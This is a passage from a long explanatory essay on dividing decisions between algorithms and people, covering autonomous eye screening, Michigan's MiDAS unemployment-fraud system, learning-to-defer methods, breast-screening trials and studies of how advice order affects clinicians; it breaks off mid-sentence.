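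Reaching more patients is a separate argument for leaving the person out. If only 22 percent of patients see an examiner, and those patients are typical, even a flawless examiner would find only about 22 percent of the disease. A machine that tests everyone and catches 87 percent finds far more, and part of its advantage comes from giving patients the result before they go home. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics, also found that autonomous screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care, though the study did not use random assignment.

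When the system makes a mistake, the manufacturer takes on liability by contract instead of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls exceptional. Without such a contract, several parties could be liable to a harmed patient. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists the manufacturer, the developer, the institution that deploys the system and whoever maintains it.

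By 2026 autonomous eye screening was an established product with limited use. Medicare set a national payment of $45.36 per screening in 2021, according to KFF Health News, and the trade magazine CRST (2026) credits the payment code with spreading the technology to primary care clinics, community health centres and pharmacies. IDx-DR's maker reports more than 1,000 clinics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the maker's staff, reports trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. But a US cohort study covered in Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* found that fewer than 5 percent of patients with diabetes had retinal imaging, and that very little of it was done by AI. One obstacle is installation, since it took Stanford about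 a year to connect the system to the hospital's computers.

### Three objections

Eye screening has advantages that a child-abuse hotline lacks. Specialists can check the machine's results against whether patients have the disease, a false alarm means one more appointment, and a patient whose disease the machine misses can be screened again in a year.

The hotline model predicts removal from home, which is only a proxy for abuse. Screeners rely on proxies too, because they can't observe abuse directly. The model's target is at least written down, so researchers can compare it with hospital injuries or replace it with a better one, but that doesn't make removal the right target. A machine-only hotline would also make the problem worse over time if nobody investigated low-scoring reports, because the county would stop learning whether low scores were safe. Investigating a random sample of those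 reports would let it keep checking.

Critics also point out that the model may not include what the caller has just said. Adding the current allegations, as the second Allegheny version did, answers part of the objection, but the screener still hears details that a database reduces to a category of neglect. In Meehl's example, a formula might give a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it.

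Meehl's followers reply that experts who are allowed to make exceptions make too many, and that the bad ones outweigh the good. The bail study supports this, since judges with a defendant in front of them did worse than a model with only the file. The same may not be true of screeners, who can question the caller and look for facts that no file contains. Researchers have examined whether screeners' exceptions help, partly by simulating algorithm-only decisions in child protection.

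The remaining objection is that somebody must still decide how bad a missed case is compared with a needless investigation. No data can establish that it is nine times as bad, and a programmer who picks the threshold is making policy. Supporters can accept this and reply that screeners already weigh the two mistakes, each in their own way and without telling anyone, while a published ratio is something parents and elected officials could dispute. This reply is weaker when the harm from a mistake varies from case to case. A needless visit may do little harm to one family and frighten another into avoiding doctors and schools. An agency can set separate thresholds for groups it can define in advance, such as infants, but it can't foresee every difference that a person would notice.

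### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Opponents of machine-only decisions often cite the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency introduced in 2013. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. A state review of over 22,000 of these accusations found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

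MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers had paid them. One problem was that it spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and honestly reported no income after that, averaging would give about $460 for every week, including the weeks without work, and the report would look false.

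The software then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how anyone who failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, was automatically found to have committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she never saw the questionnaire, owed about $7,100 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The state could take such debts from tax refunds and wages. Carr's (2024) *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that some claimants lost their homes.

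In many cases MiDAS decided alone, but it made no predictions. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written. It never estimated the probability that a claimant had lied, and it could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. Staff could apply the same logic trees by hand, and would then have reached the same wrong answers.

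The cost rule would not have allowed what the agency did. If only 7 percent of the accused had committed fraud, accusing the whole group made sense only if missing a fraud was more than 13 times as bad as accusing an innocent person. That weighting is indefensible for an agency that was recovering a few thousand dollars at a time and driving people into bankruptcy. MiDAS also treated a discrepancy between two records as grounds for a final finding and a penalty, when it might have justified a closer look.

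Automation still made the damage much greater. A few examiners with a bad rule could not have accused tens of thousands of people in under two years, and they might have noticed that nobody was answering the questionnaires. The state stopped the automated findings in 2015 and later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer found. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million payment, which a court approved in January 2024.

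A consulting firm had advised the agency to have the software recommend each decision and an examiner review it, with the examiner needing a manager's approval to disagree. Allegheny County later adopted much the same procedure for its high-risk reports. In Michigan, the procedure would have protected claimants only if examiners had been free to look beyond the logic trees. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

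## The case for dividing the cases between machine and human

The argument for a joint decision is that people and models do well on different cases, so an agency can make fewer mistakes by giving each case to whichever handles that kind better.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) give an invented example in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from patients' records. The records come in two equally common types. The doctors are off by an average of 1.15 grades on the first type and 0.35 on the second, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm is better overall, with an average error of 0.5 against the doctors' 0.75. But if the hospital used the algorithm for the first type and the doctors for the second, the average error would fall to 0.275.

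Dividing the cases can beat both the doctors and the algorithm only if each is better than the other on some type of case. It can still work if both do worse on the same type. In another of the paper's examples, both make more errors on the first type, but the doctors are much worse than the algorithm on that type and much better on the second, so the same division again brings the average error down to 0.275. Patients whose records stay with the doctors don't gain, since they get the same quality of decision as before.

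There are good reasons to expect such differences. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a model may train on a huge number of past cases but has the same limited set of facts about each, while a person has seen far fewer cases but brings a lifetime of other experience. People are bad at noticing small differences between numbers, but they can reason about causes from very little data.

### The reject option

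The simplest way to divide cases is to let the model decline cases where its prediction is uncertain. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, and set out the best rule for using it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that if the designer sets a fixed penalty for each rejected case, the machine should abstain whenever the expected penalty for its best guess is higher.

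Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of 0.1. If the machine assigns a 95 percent probability to a character being a 7, answering has an expected penalty of 0.05, so it answers. At 80 percent, the expected penalty is 0.2, so it rejects the character. The machine therefore answers only when the probability is at least 90 percent. Lowering the penalty for rejection leads to fewer errors and more rejected cases, a trade-off that Chow's paper describes.

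*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. A hotline could likewise require more certainty for the software to close a report than to open an investigation.

A more basic problem is that Chow's rule does not account for who handles the rejected cases. It applies the same penalty to every rejection, as if that person were equally reliable on all of them.

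### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the choice of who decides a case also depends on how accurate the person is likely to be. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

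The method chooses a model and a passing rule together so that the whole system makes the smallest total loss on past cases. With every term written as a cost, the loss is

L = Σ [ (1 − sᵢ) × ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ × ( ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + c ) ]

- L is the total loss, and Σ adds up the losses of all the cases, numbered i.
- yᵢ is the right answer in case i.
- mᵢ is the model's answer, and hᵢ is the person's.
- ℓ measures how bad an answer is when the right one is yᵢ. It is zero for a correct answer.
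- sᵢ is 1 if the model passes the case to the person and 0 if the model decides it.
- c is the added cost of each pass, such as the person's time.

When the model decides a case, sᵢ is 0 and only the model's half of the formula counts. When it passes the case to the person, sᵢ is 1 and only the person's half counts, which covers their mistakes and time. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is constant.

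Researchers tested the method on records of criminal defendants and patients. They had no usable data on real decision-makers, so they used a second computer model, with one extra fact about each case, as a stand-in for the human. In one experiment they reversed the stand-in's decisions about younger defendants 30 percent of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the model it was helping. The best combinations of the two still outperformed either alone, because they sent the stand-in more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. A model that used only its own confidence to choose which cases to send did not get this benefit.

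### A worked example

In the county that regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless investigation, a machine working alone would investigate reports with a risk above 10 percent. If the county adds a screener whose decisions have an expected loss of 0.4 per case and whose time adds another 0.1, passing a report to the screener has a total expected loss of 0.5.

For a report with risk p, closing it has an expected loss of 9p and investigating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should close the report if 9p is below 0.5, which means a risk below about 5.6 percent, and investigate it if 1 − p is below 0.5, which means a risk above 50 percent. It should pass all other reports to a human.

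| Estimated risk | Cost if machine closes | Cost if machine investigates | Cost of passing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Machine closes |
| 8% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 70% | 6.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Machine investigates |

A rule based only on confidence would divide these reports differently. A machine that referred every case with a confidence below 90 percent to the screener would close the report with an 8 percent risk, because its confidence that nothing is wrong is 92 percent. That is a poor choice when missing a case does so much harm. The machine would also refer the report with a 70 percent risk, although investigating straight away is better than asking the screener.

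If the screener's expected loss is 0.85 and their time adds 0.1, passing a case to them has a total expected loss of 0.95. The machine's expected loss is never higher than 0.9, which it reaches at a risk of 10 percent, so it should pass no cases. With these losses for errors and time, the screener is worth consulting only if their expected loss is below 0.8.

The example gives the screener the same expected loss on every report, which is unrealistic. Learning to defer lets that loss vary. Two reports might both have a risk of 20 percent, so that the machine's best choice is to investigate, with an expected loss of 0.8. One comes from a school nurse who can answer detailed questions, and on such reports the screener's expected loss is 0.3. Passing it to the screener brings the total to 0.4, so the machine should pass it. The other is an anonymous message with no details, where the screener's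 expected loss is 0.9. Passing it brings the total to 1.0, so the machine should keep it, even though its risk estimate is the same for both reports.

### Training the model and the passing rule together

The loss above is hard for a computer to minimise. A training program improves a model by making many small changes to its weights, but most of these changes don't alter any decision, so the program has no guide to how to adjust them. Designers therefore train on a smoother substitute loss and hope that it leads to the same decisions.

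Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute loss that works for any number of possible answers and proved that it is "consistent", meaning that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the same decisions as minimising the real loss. When all mistakes are equally bad and time is not counted, the best rule is to pass a case to the person if they are at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

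Their method treats "pass" as one more possible answer. A hotline model would have three outputs, for screening in, screening out and passing, which add up to 1. For each past case, the training loss is

−log q(right answer) − [person was right] × log q(pass)

Here q is the model's output for an answer, and the square bracket equals 1 if the person's recorded decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training therefore always raises the output for the right answer, and also raises the output for passing when the person was right.

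Suppose that 70 percent of reports of a certain kind are true cases, and that screeners decide 80 percent of them correctly. Training pushes the model's outputs for screening in, screening out and passing to a screener towards 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their total of 1.8. The results are 39, 17 and 44 percent, so the model passes the report to a screener. If screeners were right only 60 percent of the time, the outputs would be 44, 19 and 38 percent, and the model itself would screen the report in.

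An earlier approach trained the model on its own, estimated the person's accuracy separately and then compared the two. Mozannar and Sontag showed how this can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the person judges the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model fitted to everybody does badly on both groups, but it could do well on the smaller group if it were fitted to that group alone. It can only specialise in this way if designers take the person's strengths into account when training it. The Allegheny developers instead fitted their model to every investigated report, whether or not screeners were good at judging that kind of report.

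### Breast screening

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most scans show no cancer and radiologists are scarce, so breast screening has become the main field test of sharing decisions between machine and human.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were randomly assigned to the AI group and 52,872 to the comparison group between April 2021 and December 2022.

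*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, and had a 44 percent lower reading workload. The workload reduction is close to the largest possible, since replacing two readers with one on every scan would save 50 percent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results, which addressed the worry that fewer readings would miss more cancers. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000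 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This is good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse, but the difference is too small to show that it was better on this measure. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

In MASAI, the software determined how many radiologists read each scan. At least one read every scan, and radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The trial introduced this sorting together with the software's marks on the scans, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the extra cancers found.

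Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, but it did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use software made by Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the authors. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

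The software labelled the least suspicious 56.7 percent of scans "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become invasive. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077. Of those 1,077 women, 204 had cancer, accounting for about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group.

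Radiologists also read the scans that the software labeled "normal", so no scan was cleared by software alone. In the AI group, they found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women with that label. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all of these scans without a reader, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate 15 percent lower.

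This scenario strongly supports letting software clear the safest scans, but it probably understates how many cancers would be missed. It counts a cancer in a "normal" scan only if a radiologist spotted it, so it leaves out those that both the software and the radiologists missed, which would show up later as interval cancers.

Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a rule that Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands studied using 41,469 scans from the national screening programme. If the model's uncertainty is low enough, its result alone determines whether the woman is recalled. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the model's cancer estimate for the most suspicious area, which is highest when the estimated chance of cancer is one half. The researchers set the thresholds on half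 of the patients and tested them on the other half.

Radiologists would have read only 61.9 percent of the scans. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9 with two radiologists reading every scan, and the detection rate would have stayed at 6.6 per 1,000. The model was much more accurate on scans where its certainty was high, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.87 on the others. But radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain scans, and this overlap in difficult cases may be why the rule would have saved work without finding more cancers.

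In this simulation, 38 percent of scans had no human reader, but radiologists had actually read all of them between 2003 and 2018. If the model recommended recalling a woman whom the radiologists had not recalled, there were no follow-up tests to show whether it was right. Verboom's team plans a study on new patients.

In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues also used past data to test the cost model in which an algorithm clears low-risk scans and a radiologist reads the rest. The test used 25,657 scans and 18 algorithms from a public contest. The organisers had offered a million dollars for an algorithm that could beat radiologists, but none did.

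Sharing the work with the best algorithm was still cheaper than relying on radiologists alone. If the algorithm and lawsuits over missed cancers were both cheap, the cost per scan fell from $497.92 to $343.69 (31 percent). If both were expensive, it fell from $553.10 to $456.53 (17.5 percent), and only the four best algorithms were worth using. An algorithm can therefore be worse than radiologists overall but still good enough to pick out scans they don't need to read.

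These savings are probably somewhat optimistic. Ahsen and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold using the same scans on which they measured its cost. They also assumed that radiologists would be just as accurate if they saw only the riskier scans. In fact, radiologists had read every scan, including the low-risk ones that the calculation treated as unread.

In all four studies, at least one radiologist checked every woman's result. The studies also tested simpler methods than learning to defer. MASAI, PRAIM and the Dutch rule sorted scans by the model's output alone, as Chow's rule does, and the cost model used one average figure for radiologists' accuracy. It is still unknown whether a system that adapts to each radiologist's strengths would do better in a real clinic.

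### Splitting a budget between scores and checks

Some agencies can pay to check someone's true status, such as by visiting a household to verify its income, before they commit larger sums to the case. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between such checks, which they call "screening", and direct help based on a risk score.

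The best policy divides people into three groups by risk score. The agency helps the highest-scoring group without checking them. It checks the next group and helps those who qualify. It neither checks nor helps the rest. Checking the top group would waste money because nearly all of them qualify, and checking the bottom group would find too few who qualify to justify the expense.

Suppose the benefit costs $1,000 and a check costs $200. If the agency gives the benefit directly to people with a 90 percent chance of qualifying, it wastes an average of $100 on each, which is less than the price of a check. With a 60 percent chance it wastes $400, so it should check first. The two costs are equal at 80 percent. In general, the boundary between direct help and checks is

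1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of the benefit)

This boundary depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The size of the budget and the spread of risk in the population determine how far down the checks go. The agency should not check anyone if its money runs out before it has helped everybody above the boundary, or if a check costs as much as the benefit.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied the policy to records of landmine clearance in Colombia. With their best model and no checks, 39 percent of the areas chosen for clearance were contaminated. With as many checks as there were areas to clear, the figure rose to 70 percent. On US census data, the share of people correctly chosen for a low-income programme rose from 65 to 80 percent. Checking at random helped far less, raising the figures from 35 to 39 percent for landmine clearance and from 60 to 65 percent for the low-income programme.

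At the Allegheny hotline, a field screen, which is a short visit, is a check of this kind, and a full investigation is the expensive service. If a visit cost a fifth as much as an investigation, the county would investigate without a visit only where the chance of finding a serious problem was above 80 percent. The removal rate was far below 80 percent even in the tool's top risk group. If removal is the test of a serious problem, then the county should visit first in almost every case where the law lets it choose. But the calculation assumes that a visit always reveals the truth, and a short visit can miss abuse.

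### Measuring human error

An agency can't tell which cases people handle better unless it knows how often those people are wrong. In the worked example, the choice between the machine and the screener depends on whether the screener's expected loss is 0.4 or 0.85. A hospital can estimate this loss by following patients for a few years, but a hotline has much less evidence because of selective labels.

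Madras and colleagues reply that the data need not come from the person who will receive the cases. Different decision-makers tend to make similar mistakes, so designers could pool many people's decisions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 method that works even when an expert's answer is missing and also controls how much work each expert gets.

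These replies help when human decisions are missing, but the hotline lacks the right answers to check decisions against. Having two screeners judge the same report would show how often they disagree, but they could agree and both be wrong. Investigating a random sample of closed reports would also help, though it would mean visiting some families without a specific reason. Until a county does something like this, it can divide reports by the model's confidence, but it has little basis for claiming that its screeners are better at judging the reports it passes to them.

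### How people treat the cases they receive

The calculation also assumes that people decide a passed case as they would in their ordinary work. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, an experiment with wildlife conservation images. People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had passed the case to them but did not see what it had predicted.

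A person's accuracy therefore depends partly on the design. It makes sense to measure that accuracy with the real message on the screen and the real mix of cases, and then to set the thresholds again. If a hotline passed screeners only the reports with middling risk scores, they would also have no easy cases during the day, and their past record might be a poor guide to how well they would do.

PRAIM hints at how a label might affect radiologists who still read every scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on scans without a label. In the AI group, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 "normal" scans, compared with 0.23 per 1,000 in the comparison group, where the software gave scans the same label but radiologists did not see it. Less careful reading could explain the difference, but the counts are very small (20 and 25 cancers) and the groups were not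 randomly assigned. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with "normal" scans, which does not suggest that they were accepting the label without checking.

### Fatigue and changing skill

A rule for passing cases from the machine to a person may become wrong within hours, because the person's accuracy can change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Most earlier methods treat a person's accuracy as fixed. Skill can also improve with practice, in which case a fixed rule passes too few cases to the person.

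Mou and colleagues' system tracks the person's recent accuracy and assigns more cases to the model when that accuracy drops. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy declined during each working day. The system's average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for a method that ignored the time of day. They had exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to compare, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain.

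They also tested the system on recorded answers from three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the simulated version of this test, most of the benefit came from knowing how each person's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback on their recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. If staff tire in a predictable way, an agency might get much of the gain by dividing cases according to a timetable.

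Passing cases to a person can tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. In the paper's model, a person improves over the first few cases and then gets worse with each additional one. Passing a fairly easy case now makes the person less reliable on a hard one later, so the system has to plan across the whole shift. It also keeps the share of cases passed within limits that the designers set. When it passed the same share of cases as earlier methods, it was more accurate, but this was again tested only with simulated people.

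A system that adapts to the person can measure their performance only on the cases it passes to them, so once it has stopped passing cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that they have recovered. Passing an occasional case would solve this. Managers could also use a running record of each person's mistakes to monitor staff. Mou and colleagues want agencies to use that record only for deciding which cases to pass. They add that people should be able to override the model when it takes over more of the work, because the model may be the one making the mistakes.

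## The case for a human decision informed by the machine

A county can also have screeners decide every report and use the model only to inform their decisions. The county gives up the savings from letting software settle some cases. Supporters accept this because screeners learn things about a family that are missing from the model's data and have to consider more than the one outcome the model predicts.

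*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports examples from 12 screeners and supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. One recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who got a low score because Allegheny's records didn't include treatment provided by another county. Staff screened the report in anyway. Another described people who keep reporting each other out of spite, which raises the score whatever is happening at home. A supervisor wondered how to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and has lived responsibly since.

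Facts like these can change the right decision even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a county investigates when the estimated risk is above 10 percent, and a family's estimate is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The caller then mentions something that callers describe six times as often in true cases as in others. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 19, or a risk of 24 percent, so the screener should investigate. This calculation is valid only if the model's estimate does not already reflect that fact.

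The model also predicts a different kind of risk from the one screeners assess, according to all five workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked. They mostly want to know whether a child is in danger now or in the next few months, while the model predicts removal within two years. One gave the example of older teenagers, who may well end up in the system but are often in less danger because they spend less time at home.

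Finally, a supervisor can ask a screener why they closed a report and check the answer against the file, which isn't possible with a score of 14 because the number comes without a reason.

### A warning in the corner of a slide

Oh's example of a fail-safe comes from *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019), which describes a tool for deciding which patients with severe heart failure should get an implanted pump. The pump can extend life, but many patients die soon after the operation.

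Hospitals had rarely used earlier tools of this kind. Doctors thought most pump decisions were routine and saw no need for help, and the senior doctors who made them were seldom at a computer when they did so. Yang and colleagues therefore put the prediction where those doctors would see it anyway, on the slides for the meeting where the whole team discusses each patient. Their software fills in the slides from the medical record, which saves staff some tedious work. It also adds a small chart in the top-right corner showing the patient's chance of survival with a pump, along with the most likely causes of death.

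The doctors can ignore the chart if it matches what they already think, but if it doesn't, everybody in the room can see the conflict. The designers hoped this would press the senior doctor to explain the decision. A nurse who disagreed could also point to the chart, without having to claim to know more than a surgeon.

This is a looser kind of fail-safe than the one Oh defines, because the chart is always on the slide. The software has no record of the doctors' opinion, so it can't detect a disagreement or interrupt anyone. A true fail-safe needs the person to decide first, as in the German PRAIM study, where the alert appeared after a radiologist had judged a scan to be clear but the software had flagged it as suspicious. Allegheny screeners already record their own ratings before they run the tool, so the county could build a fail-safe of this kind.

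Yang and colleagues took the slides to three American hospitals, interviewed 17 clinicians and presented the design at two of the hospitals' meetings. None of the interviewees objected to having a prediction in the meeting, and both doctors and nurses liked the idea of a tool that slowed them down "only when necessary". But the hospitals would not allow a test on current patients, so the researchers used invented ones. Long silences followed the presentations, because the clinicians felt unable to judge a patient they had never met. Some took the survival chart to mean that a pump was futile, while others took the same chart to mean that the team should operate before the patient got worse.

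The researchers could not tell whether the chart would slow doctors down at the right moments. The study is decent evidence that doctors would tolerate such a tool, but it provides no evidence that the tool would catch mistakes.

It also complicates the argument that humans know things a model doesn't. Clinicians spoke of "X factors" that a model would miss. A surgeon said that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a healthier, less motivated one, which is a good reason to depart from a prediction. But the same surgeon said that a run of deaths damages a team's official rating, so the team has to take some lower-risk patients before it can accept another risky one. The model leaves out that consideration too, but few patients would want it to affect the decision.

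A fail-safe that interrupts people has to be right often enough that they keep paying attention. Suppose a screener is right in 90 of 100 cases and a model in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases. The screener will be right in 18 of these and the model in only eight, so more than two-thirds of the alerts will be false alarms. Staff would soon learn to dismiss them. The designers can avoid this by limiting alerts to cases where the model is very confident, but they will then miss some of the eight errors the model could have caught.

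### Turning loan data into a face

An information aid should help a person reason without telling them what to decide. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, found a way to train one. An ordinary model learns to make accurate predictions, which help only if people follow them. Theirs learns to present each case in whatever form leads people to the best decisions. It minimises

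L = Σ ℓ( yᵢ, h(φ(xᵢ)) )

As in learning to defer, yᵢ is the right answer, ℓ is how bad a decision is, and Σ is the sum over all cases. The other symbols are new.

- xᵢ is the data on case i.
- φ turns the data into something to look at, such as a chart or a face.
- h is the decision a person makes after looking at it.

The difficulty is h. A training program needs to calculate how a small change in the picture would change the decision, and there is no formula for a person. The researchers get around this with a loop:

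1. They show people the current pictures and record what they decide.
2. They fit a small neural network that imitates those decisions.
3. They adjust the pictures until the imitation makes fewer mistakes.
4. They show the new pictures to people and start again, because the imitation is reliable only for pictures like the ones it has learned from.

In a first test, 12 computer science students looked at clouds of points that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. Over five rounds, the software found better angles, and the students' accuracy rose from 68 to 91 percent, though nobody told them which answers were right. The starting view contained enough information for a computer to classify every cloud, but people could not read it.

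The main test used real loans from the online lender Lending Club. Online workers saw the most important facts about each application next to a face whose expression depended on the data. The face represented a computer assistant, not the applicant, and workers had to pass a quiz to show they understood this. The researchers did not tell them how to use the face. Over six rounds and about 6,000 decisions, the software learned which expressions helped.

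Workers who saw only the data were right 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who also saw the trained face and about 50 percent for guessing. Showing workers the model's estimated probability of repayment instead of the face worked almost exactly as well. The model alone would have been right 73 percent of the time.

The face gave workers more information than a yes or no would have. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among applications that should have led to the same decision. The face also seems to have kept workers thinking about the application. Those who saw it reported relying on the data at least as much as on the advice in 83 percent of responses, compared with 47 percent for those who saw a probability.

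Still, the face did not improve accuracy over a plain number, and it would make decisions harder to explain. A screener would struggle to justify an investigation to a supervisor by citing the assistant's worried expression. For a public agency, the training method is more promising than the face.

A third test, with simulated doctors, shows how the method could help people who have information the model lacks. A patient's risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient had waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctor could observe the delay, but the model had data on race and income, which were correlated with it. Trained in the usual way, the model used race and income as substitutes for the delay and was right 89 percent of the time on its own. A doctor who then added the delay counted it twice, and accuracy dropped to 67 percent. When Hilgard and colleagues trained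 the model to account for the doctor adding the delay, it no longer used race and income to estimate it, and the doctor and model together got every case right.

The Allegheny tool's makers did the opposite when they gave the second version the current allegations, which screeners already had.

### Before or after the person's own judgement

Designers also have to choose whether the advice appears before or after people give their own answer. Asking people to answer first seems safer, since it keeps the machine from shaping their first impression. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders using past medical cases. In one study, 14 radiologists examined 240 knee scans, half in each order. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) to one order or the other. Two more studies, with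 16 orthopaedists and 256 endoscopists, had everyone answer before seeing the advice.

The researchers also simulated an arrangement in which nobody sees the AI's answer. If the first person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case afresh and makes the final decision.

| Percent correct | People alone | AI alone | AI's answer first | Person's answer first | Second person if AI disagrees (simulated) |
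|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 87 |
| ECG | 54 | 70 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
| Spine X-ray | 79 | 78 | Not tested | 88 | 89 |
| Endoscopy | 77 | 82 | Not tested | 80 | 85 |

People did better when they saw the AI's answer first than when they answered first, by 7 and 16 percentage points in the two direct comparisons. In Cabitza and colleagues' figures, people who answered first did worse than the AI alone in three of the four tasks, which contradicts their claim that combining people with AI always beat using either alone.

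The knee study suggests why. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 68 percent of scans both before and after they saw its answer, so its advice had almost no net effect. Only two answers were possible, so whenever they disagreed, either the radiologist or the AI was right. Radiologists who always picked the correct side would have been right on about 94 percent of scans. They seem to have mostly defended their first answer after committing to it.

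The simulated arrangement avoids this, because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. If people are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected accuracy is

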